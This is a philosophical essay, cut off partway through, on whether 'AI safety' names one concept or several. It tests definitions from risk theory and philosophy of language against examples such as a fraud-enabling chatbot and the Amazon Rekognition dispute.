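# Is AI Safety One Concept or Several?

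## What would make safety one concept or several?

"AI safety" is the usual name for work that aims to prevent artificial intelligence from doing harm. Researchers, companies and governments use the phrase, and also call particular systems safe or unsafe, such as self-driving cars, programs that recommend treatments to doctors, and chatbots. They may not mean the same thing each time. According to *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US National Science Foundation workshop held in February 2025, the researchers who attended had no single concise definition. Some called a system safe if it stays within set limits, such as a car that never exceeds the speed limit. Others meant a system that withstands deliberate attack, or one that can explain its behaviour and limitations to the people around it. These could be examples of a single idea, protection from harm, applied in different settings,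 or they could be several ideas that share a name.

The same chatbot can seem safe to some people and unsafe to others. A woman who asks it about her medication calls it safe because its answers are careful and have never misled her. The company that built it calls it safe because it refuses the requests most likely to lead to legal action against the company. A man who has never used it calls it unsafe because a fraudster had it write messages in the name of the man's bank, and he lost his savings. He is a third party, meaning someone affected by a system they neither built nor use.

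All three could agree on every fact. The woman appears to contradict the man and agree with the company, but if each of them means something different by "safe", she is doing neither. If they share a concept, somebody has made a mistake or has looked at only part of the evidence. If the company shares the man's concept, it owes him an explanation of how its product can be safe and yet have cost him his savings, but if it has a different concept, it can reply that its tests had nothing to do with him.

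Risk assessment distinguishes harm, hazard and risk. Harm is the injury or loss itself, here the loss of the man's savings. A hazard is anything that could cause harm, such as the chatbot's ability to imitate a bank's letters. Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. None of these depends on whether the chatbot worked as its makers intended. AI developers have tended to equate safety with a system meeting its intent, according to *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026), although a system can meet a well-meant specification and still do harm. The company wanted a program that writes fluent letters, and the chatbot met that specification even though the man lost his savings.

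### How the use of a word can vary

"Bank" can mean the edge of a river or a place that keeps money. Linguists call this kind of ambiguity, where the meanings are unrelated, homonymy. The closest example for "safe" is the noun for a steel box. The noun and the adjective express two concepts, since a safe can be unsafe, but nobody in the AI debate confuses them. Even this isn't quite a pure case of homonymy, because the box got its name from what it does. Liu (2025), in *Polysemy and Philosophy*, notes that people have traditionally used etymology or speakers' intuitions to judge whether meanings are related, and that the two methods can give different results.

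A word with several related meanings is polysemous. Aristotle's example, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Ambiguity* (2011), is "healthy". A dog is healthy in the primary sense, a diet is healthy because it promotes health, and urine is healthy because it is a sign of health. "Safe" looks similar. A child is safe when nothing threatens her, and a car seat is safe because it keeps her safe. If this account is right, there are several concepts of safety, but one cannot explain the car seat's safety without mentioning the child's. The programmer's term "type safety" is more distantly related. It means, roughly, a guarantee that a program will not treat one kind of data as another. *Science of Safe AI* lists it alongside collision avoidance in aircraft.

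Many words have several related meanings, which is mostly harmless, but a speaker can exploit this. LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026), in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, describe technical terms that have a rich everyday meaning for the public and a narrow one for specialists. A speaker who is challenged can retreat to the narrow meaning. "Alignment", one of their examples, suggests moral harmony between machines and people, but in practice often refers to training on a narrow stand-in for human preferences. A company could do the same with "safe" by advertising a safe chatbot and then telling a user who lost his savings that the word meant a good score on a refusal test. On their account, the speaker need not intend to deceive anyone, as long as the misunderstanding is foreseeable and institutions reward it.

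A single concept can cover varied cases. "Aunt" has one meaning that covers both a mother's sister and a father's sister, because it doesn't specify the side of the family. "Harm" may cover a broken leg and an emptied bank account in the same way. A concept can also have unclear boundaries and still be one concept. A chatbot that recommends a dangerous dose in one answer out of ten is not safe, and one that does so once in ten billion answers probably is. At some rates in between, a person could know everything about the chatbot and still not know whether to call it safe. This is vagueness, and "bald" and "heap" are vague in the same way. Kennedy, in *Ambiguity and vagueness*, describes this kind of uncertainty as being about what a term actually means. With an ambiguous word, the uncertainty is about which of its meanings is intended.

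A single concept can apply differently in different contexts. A man who is tall for a jockey may be short for a basketball player, but "tall" means the same in both cases. Liu contrasts polysemous words, which have several conventional senses, with words such as "I" and "today", which have a rule that determines what they refer to in each setting. The workshop report gives an example for safety. A robot that spills water in a laboratory does less harm than one that spills it in the home of a person who needs assistance. The setting changes how bad the spill is, as we would expect if safety were a single concept. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of the Columbia Convening, a meeting on openness and safety in AI, similarly calls for thresholds of acceptable risk that differ by sector. The workshop's participants all agreed that safety depends on context. This does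 not by itself show that there are several concepts of safety, though people often take it as an argument that there are.

"Safe" may also be incomplete in a way that "tall" is not. *Conceptual Blending, Form and Meaning* (Fauconnier and Turner, 2003) compares "dolphin-safe" tuna, "shark-safe" swimming and "child-safe" rooms. Dolphins and children are the possible victims and sharks are the possible attackers, but the grammar is the same. A "safe dolphin" could be one that people protect or one that will not hurt anybody. *Conceptual Blending and the Mind's Hidden Complexities* (Fauconnier and Turner, 2002) claims that "safe" prompts the hearer to imagine a scenario of danger that fits the noun and the occasion, rather than assigning a property. On this account, the woman with the medication imagines bad advice reaching her, and the man imagines fraud reaching him.

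A relation with gaps of this sort normally counts as one concept. "Taller than", for example, means the same whoever is being compared. But the noun that "safe" describes seems to fill different gaps. In "the child is safe", the child is the party protected, while in "the beach is safe", the beach is the place where there might be danger. Fauconnier and Turner treat this as one mental operation with different results. Someone who follows Aristotle on "healthy" will instead see a primary sense and a derived one, and the examples fit both accounts.

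People can also share a concept and spell it out differently. John Rawls drew this distinction for justice. The concept is the general, abstract idea that everyone recognises, and a conception is one detailed account of it, shaped by its holder's views on fairness, equality or desert. In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) apply the distinction to AI safety. They discuss the feud between researchers who worry most about existing social harms, such as biased decisions, and those who worry most about advanced AI escaping human control. Some critics accuse the latter group of a corrupt ideology about the place of artificial general intelligence in human history. Bristow and colleagues reply that those ideas belong to one specific conception of AI safety, which a critic can reject while keeping the concept. They also think it misleading to reserve "safety" for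 the risk of human extinction, because discrimination by an AI system in policing is a matter of safety for the people it affects.

On this view there is one concept, and the rival accounts of it really conflict. But the distinction between a concept and its conceptions assumes a shared concept, so it cannot show whether two camps share a general idea or only a word. There are also possibilities in between, such as Wittgenstein's "family resemblance", in which the things a word covers overlap in various ways without any feature common to all.

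### Three tests

Philosophers of language have some rough tests for whether a word has one sense or several. The pun test uses the word once where both of its supposed senses have to apply. "The colours and the feathers are light" sounds like a joke, because "light" has to mean both "not dark" and "not heavy". "The chatbot is safe for its users and for everybody else" may be false, but it doesn't sound like a joke, which is some evidence that "safe for" has the same sense for users and strangers. "The chatbot and the passwords are safe" is a bit odd if it means that the chatbot is harmless and that nobody can steal the passwords. So if "safe" has two senses, the likelier division is between "harmless" and "protected".

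This test is not fully reliable. "The book is interesting but weighs two kilos" sounds fine, although it appears to describe both a text and a physical object, while "The chicken is chirpy and delicious" sounds wrong. Liu points out that we can say a school caught fire "when celebrating students' graduation", but that "when visiting the museum" sounds odd, though both sentences mix the building with the people in it. The test can also wrongly suggest ambiguity. Suppose James wants to meet a man who is tall for a philosopher and Jane wants to meet one who is tall for a jockey. "James and Jane want to meet a tall man" then sounds slightly wrong, yet few people would call "tall" ambiguous. *Ambiguity Tests, Polysemy, and Copredication* defends such tests against the charge that they fail for polysemy, on the ground that the charge assumes a disputed theory of sentences like the one about the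 book, but it accepts that the tests may be much harder to carry out than philosophers had thought.

The contradiction test checks whether two people who seem to disagree really do. "That bank isn't a bank" can be true because "bank" has two meanings, but "She is an aunt but she isn't an aunt" cannot. With two speakers, we can let each say in full what they meant and see whether they still disagree. If the woman meant "safe for me" and the man meant "not safe for me", both can be right. That doesn't show that "safe" has two meanings, since one person can say "I am hungry" and another "I am not" without conflict, even though "I" has only one meaning. But if the man says that a product which does this to anybody is not safe, whoever is asking, and the woman denies it, they contradict each other and so must share a concept, unless he is really telling her how she ought to use the word.

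The encyclopedia's entry warns that the contradiction test works badly when one sense of a word includes the other, as "dog" can mean any dog or only a male one. This could be a problem for "safe", because a chatbot that harms nobody also does not harm its user. If "safe" had both of these senses, many people would hear "It's safe but it isn't safe" as nonsense and miss a real ambiguity.

The one-rule test derives from Aristotle, who proposed looking for a definition that covers every use of a word and treating the word as ambiguous only if the search fails. "Uncle" passes because an uncle is the brother of someone who has a child. "Bank" fails because "financial institution or riverside" is just two definitions joined by "or". For safety, a candidate rule might be that a system is safe in a setting if the risk to the relevant people there is acceptable, meaning below a level that someone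 has judged tolerable. Given the facts about the laboratory and the home, we should be able to work out from the rule which spill matters more before checking how people use the word. The rule fails if we can find out who is "relevant" and what is "acceptable" only by first checking whether people call the system safe, because then it would fit any pattern of use. This seems the most useful of the tests for AI, though its result depends heavily on how strictly one applies it.

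Saul Kripke suggested also checking whether other languages have separate words for the alleged senses. This evidence is suggestive at best, since Croatian has different words for a father's brother and a mother's brother, but "uncle" is not ambiguous in English. Kripke's more general advice was "Do not posit an ambiguity unless you are really forced to", because anyone whose theory is in trouble can always claim that the counterexample uses a word in a special sense. This puts the burden of proof on those who find several concepts of safety, but the burden is not overwhelming, because ordinary speakers do miss fine differences of meaning.

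### Safe systems and the field of AI safety

So far "safe" has described systems. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) defines AI safety as the property of a system that avoids causing unintended harm to individuals, environments or institutions despite uncertainty about such things as its inputs and goals. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) instead offer a criterion for research. On what they call the Safety Conception, a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. This criterion does not compete with the definition of the property. Someone who studies the inner workings of a dangerous model may be doing AI safety research even though the work has not yet made the model safer. An electrician who repairs a robot's wiring makes the robot safer without doing AI safety research.

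It is easy to confuse safety as a property of a system, such as a chatbot, with safety as a field of work. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* remarks that influential international reports often treat "safety" as an all-encompassing effort to manage the risks of advanced AI. The choice of where to draw the field's boundary also has consequences that do not follow from the dictionary definition of "safe". Harding and Kirk-Giannini mention that it affects who collaborates with whom, which researchers count as experts, and whose concerns are heard in political discussion.

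What people mean by "AI safety" is also a separate question from what they ought to mean, and the first question has two parts. Harding and Kirk-Giannini borrow a distinction from the philosopher Sally Haslanger between a group's manifest concept, which its members believe guides their use of a term, and its operative concept, which actually guides it. They argue that many AI safety researchers would accept something like the Safety Conception if asked, but often treat work on bias or privacy as marginal. Which concept it would be best to have is a question for what philosophers call conceptual engineering. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), for instance, recommends a standard taxonomy because communities use terms such as "AI security" and "alignment" differently. Whether to adopt one definition or several clearly labelled ones depends on what people need the words for.

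Someone can therefore answer "one" to some of these questions and "several" to others without contradicting themselves. An engineer might think "safe" means the same thing for a car as for a chatbot, but still want separate research fields because the skills barely overlap. Someone else might think the word has half a dozen senses in ordinary speech, but still want a single field so that people working on fraud and people working on runaway systems have to read each other's papers.

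## Can one definition of safety cover every kind of system?

If "safe" means the same for a car as for a chatbot, one definition should fit both. *Safety is more than the antonym of risk* (2006), by the philosophers Niklas Möller, Sven Ove Hansson and Martin Peterson, is one of the most detailed attempts at such a definition. It is about the decisions societies make on technology in general, not about AI. It argues against the view that safety is just the opposite of risk, which implies that making a bridge safer is always the same as making it less risky.

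In *Analysing Safety*, Möller (2005) complained that safety researchers rarely define their central term. One definition he found in writing on nuclear power described safety as what provides protection, averts danger and fosters confidence. This definition combines protection from danger, which a wall can provide, with confidence, which good public relations might produce.

A single definition is hard to find partly because people use "safe" in both an absolute and a relative sense. In the absolute sense, something is safe only if it carries no risk. No car is safe in this sense, because there is always some chance of a crash. Some writers on aviation have likewise defined safety as the absence of accidents. In the relative sense, the risk only has to be low enough, so a car with working airbags and a low chance of crashing can count as safe. The US Supreme Court used the relative sense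 when it said that "safe" does not mean free of risk. Almost nothing is safe in the absolute sense, including staying at home, so a definition that helps people choose between bridges or chatbots has to be relative.

People also disagree about whether safety depends on the facts or on what somebody believes. A passenger can feel safe in an aircraft with a cracked wing, so belief is not enough. But we mostly cannot know the facts that would make safety fully objective. Engineers may know how often a particular valve has failed, but they have to estimate how often the whole plant will fail, because they have no long record of failures at similar plants. Möller concludes that a strictly objective concept of safety is unattainable. He proposes an intersubjective one, roughly a judgement that informed people could share on the best evidence they have. His thesis, *Safety and decision-making* (2006),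 reaches the same conclusion.

The fact that we can only estimate safety doesn't by itself show that safety is intersubjective. Thermometer readings are estimates too, and nobody infers from this that temperature is intersubjective. The conclusion follows only if our ignorance is part of what safety is, and not just an obstacle to measuring it. Möller, Hansson and Peterson base their argument for this on their account of what the definition should contain.

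### What belongs in the definition

They consider four candidates: harm, probability, epistemic uncertainty and control. Harm and probability are straightforward. Nobody would call avoiding a blank lottery ticket a matter of safety, because drawing one is unwanted but not bad enough to count as harm. If two products can cause the same injury, the one that causes it less often is safer, other things being equal.

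Risk analysts commonly combine the two in a single number, the expected harm. For each possible outcome they multiply the probability *p* by the severity *h*, and then they add up the results:

expected harm = *p*₁*h*₁ + *p*₂*h*₂ + … + *p*ₙ*h*ₙ

There is a good argument for using this number when the same kind of decision comes up repeatedly. Actual losses then tend towards expected losses, so always choosing the lowest figure should keep the total harm down. The argument is less convincing for a decision that comes up once. Möller imagines choosing between two medicines for a whole population. The first has a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing a million people and will otherwise kill nobody, so its expected harm is 10 deaths. The second is equally likely to kill 30 people or nobody, so its expected harm is 15 deaths. The first has the lower expected harm, but many reasonable people would call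 the second safer because it cannot kill more than 30. The formula also needs a scale for severity. A death is worse than a broken leg, but it is far from clear how many broken legs would be as bad as a death.

The more distinctive proposal is to add epistemic uncertainty. Suppose two AI systems do the same job and can cause the same kind of harm. System A has caused 1,000 harms in a million uses, and system B has caused one harm in a thousand uses. The estimated rate for both is one harm per thousand uses. The 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true rates that fit the record reasonably well) is about 0.94 to 1.06 harms per thousand uses for A, but about 0.03 to 5.6 for B. If B's true rate were 5.6 per thousand, a thousand uses would still produce at most one harm about one time in forty, so we can't confidently rule that rate out from B's record so far.

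A and B are equally safe if safety is only low expected harm and we take the estimated rates at face value. But Möller, Hansson and Peterson's analysis implies that B is less safe, because we know much less about B than about A.

One could object that B might be five times as harmful as A but might also be less than a thirtieth as harmful, and that it seems unfair to count only the bad possibility. The best answer is that people usually ask whether something is safe to find out whether they can rely on it, and the chance that B is better than it looks gives them no reason to rely on it yet. Möller has a similar case about an old wooden bridge in the jungle. Villagers say that such bridges collapse less than once in ten thousand crossings. At another bridge, a team of scientists inspects the structure carefully and puts the chance of collapse at one in five thousand. The second figure is worse,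 but a traveller might sensibly feel that the second bridge is safer to cross.

A Bayesian, who treats ignorance as a matter of probability, may think that none of this requires an extra dimension. Suppose she starts by regarding every possible rate of harm as equally likely. After one harm in a thousand uses, she should expect B to cause about two harms per thousand, while her figure for A stays at about one. Expected harm alone now ranks B below A. But somebody with a different starting assumption would get a different figure from the same record. And even if we adjusted B's record until the two averages matched again, B's true rate would still be much less certain than A's. Hansson's *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004) notes that the only clear cases of known probabilities are idealised ones, such as dice and coins that we suppose to be fair. With new technology, the estimate may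 depend heavily on the starting assumption.

Engineering practice gives the proposal some support. Builders prefer fireproof materials to flammable ones kept at a low temperature, even if the cooling system has an excellent record, because fireproof materials remove the hazard and leave less to go wrong in unforeseen ways. Möller argues in his thesis that several standard principles of safety engineering make sense only if their purpose is to reduce uncertainty as well as risk. Hansson (2006) writes in *Safe Design* that designers also have to deal with hazards that nobody can assign a meaningful probability.

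Control, the fourth candidate, should not be part of the definition. Control matters when it changes the probability or severity of harm, and the definition already includes both. More control can also make a system less safe. A plane whose pilot could never switch off the autopilot sounds alarming, but a nuclear plant that depends on frequent decisions by its staff is more dangerous than one that runs almost automatically if the staff are badly trained, or if adjustments have to be made faster than any human can make them. Counting control separately would count the same benefit twice, and would sometimes count a danger as a benefit.

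Möller, Hansson and Peterson express the result as a comparison, "x is at least as safe as y". So x is safer than y if x is at least as safe as y but y is not at least as safe as x, and they are equally safe if each is at least as safe as the other. The comparison is easy when x is no worse than y in severity, probability and uncertainty, as with A and B, which differ only in uncertainty.

If we add a system C that causes two harms per thousand uses, a rate confirmed over a million uses, then B has the lower estimate and C has the firmer one. To rank them, somebody has to decide how much a firm estimate is worth. Decision theorists disagree about how to measure this kind of uncertainty. Some use a range of possible probabilities, while others rate the reliability of each possible probability. Perhaps neither B nor C is at least as safe as the other. That would be awkward for a regulator,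 but it wouldn't show that "safe" has two meanings. "Healthier" has the same problem when one person has a bad heart and another has bad lungs.

### Aven's reply

Terje Aven, a risk researcher, replied in *Safety is the antonym of risk for some perspectives of risk* (2009) that whether safety is the opposite of risk depends on how one defines risk. If risk is expected harm, safety is more than its opposite. But one can also define risk as uncertainty about an activity's consequences, combined with their severity. That definition already includes what Möller, Hansson and Peterson wanted to add to safety, so it makes safety and risk opposites.

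This is mostly a disagreement about the word "risk". Both sides can say that B is less safe than A, and for the same reason. If experts define risk differently but still agree about which systems are safer, that is some evidence that they share a concept of safety.

"Safety" and "risk" may still not be perfect opposites. If a town has a high risk of plague and a slightly lower risk of cholera, it sounds odd to say its people are safer from cholera, because "safer" suggests that they are doing reasonably well. It's hard to know how much this example shows. "Cleaner" also sounds odd when we compare two filthy kitchens, probably because of when we bother to use the word rather than what it means.

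### Can science measure safety without making value judgements?

Aven's reply leaves open who decides how the ingredients of safety combine. Many risk analysts divide the work into two stages, in which scientists measure the risk and then politicians or managers decide whether to accept it. On this view, values enter only at the second stage. Möller argues that they also enter at the first, and that risk and safety cannot be reduced to natural facts established through physics or statistics alone.

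The comparison of B with C gave one reason for doubt, since the records alone do not determine how much ignorance should count against a system. Another concerns how harm is distributed. Some roads have steel cables along the edge to stop cars from leaving the carriageway. The cables save many drivers but can kill motorcyclists, who would often have been better off leaving the road. Because there are far more cars than motorcycles, the cables reduce the expected harm overall. When Möller discussed the case, Sweden was installing more of them and Norway had banned them. The total number of deaths may not settle whether the cables make the road safer.

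A critic can say that the cables do make the road safer and that the objection is about fairness to motorcyclists. That seems a natural way to talk, and Möller admits that intuitions vary. But he only needs to show that the lower total isn't enough to conclude that the road with cables is safer, not that the road is less safe.

People also rely on values when they decide how low a risk must be to count as safe and which harms to include. Suppose that planes have fewer fatal accidents per journey than cars, but that many fatal car crashes are suicides. Möller thinks it would be wrong to include the suicides when comparing the safety of planes and cars, although the physical damage is the same. A similar choice arises for the chatbot and the man who lost his savings to a fraudster. People who agree on everything in the transaction records could still disagree about whether the fraudster's intent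 is a reason to leave the fraud out of the chatbot's safety record.

Defenders of the scientific view reply that all science involves some judgement, for instance about whether a simple theory is better than a complicated one, and we don't conclude from this that mass is a matter of values. Möller answers that the values in a safety assessment are of a different kind. Scientists are usually most careful to avoid accepting something false, so they wait for strong evidence before announcing an effect. Someone assessing a new chemical may have more reason to worry about missing a real danger. Choosing which error to guard against more means deciding how bad each would be for the people affected.

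Möller therefore classes safety as what philosophers call a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates. When we call an act "cruel", for example, we describe what someone did and also condemn it. Body mass index only describes, since anyone can calculate it from height and weight and judge afterwards whether the figure is unhealthy. If Möller is right, safety is more like cruelty, and someone who didn't understand why we care about safety could not reliably identify which things are safe.

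None of this makes safety a matter of opinion. A project summary on CORDIS, the European Union's database of research results, reports Möller's conclusion that the evaluative side of risk and safety does not threaten their objective side. People with different moral views can also share a single concept of cruelty and argue about what falls under it, so differences in values do not give us several concepts of safety. But the evaluative side does mean that, under any definition, accident figures alone cannot establish that AI or anything else is safe.

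### The analysis in machine learning

Kush Varshney, a researcher at IBM, brought this approach to AI in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (2016). He explains safety in terms of risk, epistemic uncertainty and harm, much as Möller and Hansson do, and argues that the usual way of training machine-learning systems fits this definition poorly. The standard method adjusts a system until its average error on a set of examples is as low as possible. That may be enough for a program that recommends films, but in one that helps decide on medical treatment, the average can hide a rare but terrible mistake, and the examples may differ from the patients the system is later used on. Low average error is closely related to low expected harm and leaves out the same things.

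A year later, in *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, Varshney and Homa Alemzadeh applied the definition to physical machines under computer control, programs that support decisions about people, and ordinary data products. They also looked for software equivalents of four engineering strategies. One was "safe fail", meaning that a system should do little damage when it goes wrong. A program might do this by declining to answer in a difficult case and passing it to a person.

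Varshney didn't need a new meaning of "safe" for software, although he did need new ways of achieving safety. This supports a single definition, but less strongly than it seems to, because he chose a definition and then applied it. A sufficiently general definition can fit many systems even if people mean different things when they call those systems safe.

### Habli's definition

Ibrahim Habli, a safety researcher at the University of York, defines AI safety in *On the Meaning of AI Safety* (2025) as "Freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI". He proposes this in place of the common answer to what it means for AI to be safe, which is "it depends". His definition is useful mainly because it identifies what safety depends on, which is how the AI is used, what harm that use could cause, and how much risk of that harm is acceptable.

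A definition that begins "Freedom from" describes safety as the absence of something. Habli also gives a version that begins "Protection from", which emphasizes whatever keeps the risk down, such as a monitoring system or an alert nurse. He treats protection as the means and freedom as the result.

He uses "AI" to mean a device's capability to perform functions that we normally associate with human intelligence, such as reasoning and learning. Current AI is hard for safety engineers to deal with because there is often a gap between what people want a system to do and any specification precise enough to test, and because it is often impossible to see how the system reached its answer. He also warns against using doctors' past performance as the main benchmark for a medical system, because that record may not apply to new situations. This limits what we can learn from comparisons of the form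 "x is at least as safe as y".

Habli's definition concerns the use of AI, so a model on a server is neither safe nor unsafe until somebody says what it is for. The context of use includes the software and equipment the model works with, the physical surroundings, the people who rely on it and the wider social situation. A hospital that uses a diagnostic program because it is short of staff has a different safety problem from one where a doctor has time to check every answer. Some of the context is also inside the system, as biases learned from its training data.

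"Caused by" covers direct and indirect causes. A driverless car can cause a crash directly, while a program that advises a doctor causes harm through what the doctor does next. The cause may also come long before the harm. In Habli's example, a language model gives dangerous advice about medication because its training data included promotional material. The woman who asks a chatbot about her medicine would have no way of knowing this.

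In safety engineering, "harm" has traditionally meant physical injury, then also damage to property and, more recently, to psychological health and the environment. Habli acknowledges that some people want to add discrimination, misinformation and threats to democratic institutions. He leaves open whether these belong to AI safety or to the broader field of responsible AI, but thinks developers should take them seriously either way. He also says that safety engineers treat unintended harm as an accident and malicious harm as a security event. The one-line definition seems to cover the defrauded man, since he was harmed through the use of AI, but under this distinction at least part of his case would be a security matter.

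Habli uses "risk" in the usual technical sense, but adds that it is a social construct and not an objective truth. For a system with a narrow purpose, analysts can at least list the hazards, such as misreading a "slow down" sign in fog, and try to estimate how often each will lead to harm. They may not know what people will use a general-purpose language model for, and the businesses that build products on these models often can't examine the training data.

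To decide whether a risk is "unacceptable", we have to ask who it is acceptable to and what else is at stake. Habli regards this as a social matter, and wants the people affected, or representatives they trust, to take part in the decision and to see how the benefits and risks would be distributed. In the cable example, this would give motorcyclists some say.

Developers can claim freedom from unacceptable risk only with some degree of confidence, and Habli recommends that they give their reasons in a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument that states the evidence and assumptions behind a claim of safety, so that others can look for weaknesses.

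Habli seems to have a real disagreement with Möller, Hansson and Peterson about epistemic uncertainty. The formula allows him to say that B may be as safe as A but that we should be less confident of it, whereas they say that B *is* less safe. Suppose that after a million uses B turns out to cause only 0.03 harms per thousand. The formula then allows Habli to say that B was safer than A all along and nobody knew it, which is how people often talk about a bridge that has passed inspection. Möller and his colleagues would have to say, oddly, that B became safer as the evidence came in, although nothing about B had changed. But Habli can't take full advantage of this, because he also denies that risk is simply there to be discovered. In practice, both views recommend finding out more about B before relying on it.

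### The trouble with "unacceptable"

As Möller notes, the benefits of an activity can make its risk acceptable without making the activity safe. A firefighter who enters a burning house to rescue a child takes a risk that most people would accept, but nobody would say that she is safe. Read literally, Habli's definition counts her as safe because the risk is acceptable.

Habli could reply that he is defining safety for people who have to approve or reject technologies, and that they do weigh benefits. A doctor might call a harsh cancer treatment safe for a particular patient, meaning that it is worth the risk. But claiming to define the word for these people is weaker than claiming to capture what everybody means by it. It might be better to call a system safe if its risk is low enough by a standard that applies regardless of the benefits, and to keep "acceptable" for the decision about whether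 to use it. The definition would then be closer to ordinary speech, though some regulators would probably find it less useful.

Hansson, who co-wrote the 2006 analysis, later published *Safety is an inherently inconsistent concept* (2012). If safety is inconsistent, no definition could be both coherent and faithful to the way people use the word. One argument for this is that we want the absolute and relative senses at once. We want "safe" to mean that there is nothing to worry about, but we also want it to apply to planes and medicines, which always carry some risk. Small risks also add up. A regulator could find each of a thousand food additives safe because its risk falls just below the limit, yet someone who ate all of them could be in serious danger.

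This is a difficulty for anyone who wants a fixed limit, but it needn't be a contradiction. "Safe on its own" and "safe on top of 999 others" describe different situations, and the same rule can give different answers in them. In its absolute sense, "safe" may work like "flat". People call a table flat without believing that it has no bumps, and they can apply a stricter standard if they want to do precise work on it. Even if the concept of safety turned out to be inconsistent, it could still be one concept. We might then have reason to replace it with two better ones, but that would be a decision about how to talk in future.

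A more serious objection is that the word "unacceptable" only hides the disagreement. The woman with the medication, the company and the defrauded man could all agree with Habli's definition. She finds the risk acceptable because the answers help her, the company finds it acceptable because it is unlikely to face a lawsuit, and the man doesn't find it acceptable at all. They would still disagree about whether the chatbot is safe. Even one person deciding alone may be unsure whether a risk is acceptable, because she may not know which moral theory is right. Van de Poel's *Acceptable risk under moral uncertainty* examines whether she could handle this by scoring each option under every theory she takes seriously and weighting the scores by how likely she thinks each theory is to be correct.

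Leaving acceptability out of the definition doesn't help much. Peter Ladkin, who writes on system safety, quotes Nancy Leveson's definition of safety as freedom from accidents or losses, where an accident is an event that causes at least a specified level of loss. Somebody still has to specify what counts as a loss and how much of it makes an accident. Ladkin adds that people typically agree a good deal about this, since deaths, injuries and lost money are on almost everyone's list. People agree less about what belongs on the list for AI, as Habli's remarks on discrimination and misinformation suggest.

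The best reply is that a definition doesn't have to settle every dispute that uses the word. Two people can agree that a fair wage is what a worker deserves, disagree about what a particular worker deserves, and still be arguing about fairness. Similarly, Habli's definition lets the man ask why a risk that fell on him should count as acceptable because it was acceptable to the company.

Habli's definition passes Aristotle's one-rule test only if "acceptable" means something apart from the verdict "safe". "Acceptable" has that independent meaning when a regulator has set a limit on deaths per mile and said whose deaths count. We can then work out whether a car is safe by that standard, and argue separately about whether the regulator chose well. For a general-purpose chatbot, there is often no agreed limit and no agreed list of people to consult, so the definition may well fail the test.

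## What is the case for several concepts of safety?

Even if Habli's definition fails for general-purpose chatbots, "safe" may still express a single concept, since plenty of concepts have no good definition. The case for several concepts therefore needs a further argument. Its supporters might say that the things we call safe have nothing in common, that the word has no clear boundary, or that people never stop arguing about how to use it. They might also say that groups working together on safety each mean something different by the word. Only the last of these would directly show that there are several concepts. The others, even if sound, are compatible with a single concept that is hard to define or apply.

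### Do all safe things have something in common?

Wittgenstein's best-known example of family resemblance is the word "game". *Wittgenstein's Family Resemblance Clustering Algorithm* (2026) lists board games, card games, athletic competitions and solitary amusements. Many have rules, many involve competition, and many take skill or entertain people, but they don't all share any single feature.

The argument about safety has the same form. If "safe" expressed a single concept, all safe things would share some feature that made them safe, but they don't seem to. According to *Science of Safe AI*, safety could mean type safety in a programming language, collision avoidance in an autonomous aircraft, and an absence of hallucinations (false statements presented as fact) in a chatbot. Type safety is a property of code, and a mathematician can prove it without knowing what the program is for. Collision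 avoidance depends on where the aircraft is, and avoiding hallucinations depends on whether the chatbot's sentences are true.

The definitions raised at the workshop vary just as much. Under one, a small drone is safe if it never hits the ceiling, regardless of why it doesn't. Under another, a model is unsafe if it makes a correct prediction for the wrong reasons.

The obvious reply is that all of these are ways of avoiding harm. A type error can crash a program that controls a pump, and a hallucination can lead to a patient getting the wrong dose. Some of the workshop's participants defined safety as "avoiding harm", and Harding and Kirk-Giannini use the same idea to define the research field.

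This explains why people care about these properties, but not quite when the words apply. A student's program for adding two numbers can lack type safety even if nobody would be hurt when it crashed. Missile guidance software can have type safety even though the missile is meant to kill people. So type safety is not just harm avoidance in a special setting. It probably got its name because it helps to prevent harm. If so, "safe" has at least one derived sense in computing, like "healthy" in "a healthy diet". Collision avoidance is much closer to the ordinary sense, because a collision is itself a harm, or very nearly one.

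Even if the reply fails and there is no common feature, it doesn't follow that there are several concepts. That would follow only if every concept needed a common feature, which Wittgenstein denied. He thought chess and football fall under a single concept of game, even though no feature is common to all games. If the family resemblance argument is sound, it counts against one-line definitions such as Habli's and leaves us with one loosely unified concept.

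The appeal to resemblance also doesn't explain which resemblances count, and everything resembles everything else in some way. Type safety is arguably more like correct grammar than like collision avoidance, yet we don't call a grammatical sentence safe. The most natural explanation is that the resemblances that count have to do with preventing harm.

### Amazon, the ACLU and the problem of vagueness

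*Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2019) argues that debates about AI safety suffer from vagueness. Its main example is a dispute over Rekognition, a face-recognition program sold by Amazon. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used Rekognition to compare photographs of members of Congress with a database it had built from publicly available arrest photographs. The program falsely matched 28 members. People of colour made up a disproportionate 40% of the false matches, and the ACLU concluded that the program was unsafe for uses such as law enforcement.

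Amazon replied that the ACLU had misused the product. Rekognition gives each possible match a confidence score, and the customer chooses how high the score must be before the program reports a match. The ACLU had chosen a lower threshold than Amazon recommended for a high-risk task. It also hadn't explained in detail how it built its database.

Dobbe and colleagues think that the two sides both value protection but focus on different people. Amazon had settled the program's design with the customers who would use it under contract. The ACLU was concerned with the public, including people who had signed nothing and might have to clear their names after a false match. Robustness raises a similar problem, because we could ask engineers to adapt the program to cities or ask cities to adapt their institutions to the program. The choice affects who is to blame when something goes wrong. Resilience,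 or coping with stress, depends on what people consider normal operation. Someone who thinks that no city should use face recognition will not be reassured by a program that recovers well from errors.

Part of this is ordinary vagueness, since at some rates of false matches it would be unclear whether to call the program safe for police work. But Amazon and the ACLU were arguing about whether to judge the program at the setting its maker recommends or at one that a customer can choose. This disagreement about which uses count would remain even if "safe" had a sharp boundary.

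In a longer version of *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021) compare three accounts of vagueness. They use the old puzzle about when a heap of sand stops being a heap if someone removes one grain at a time.

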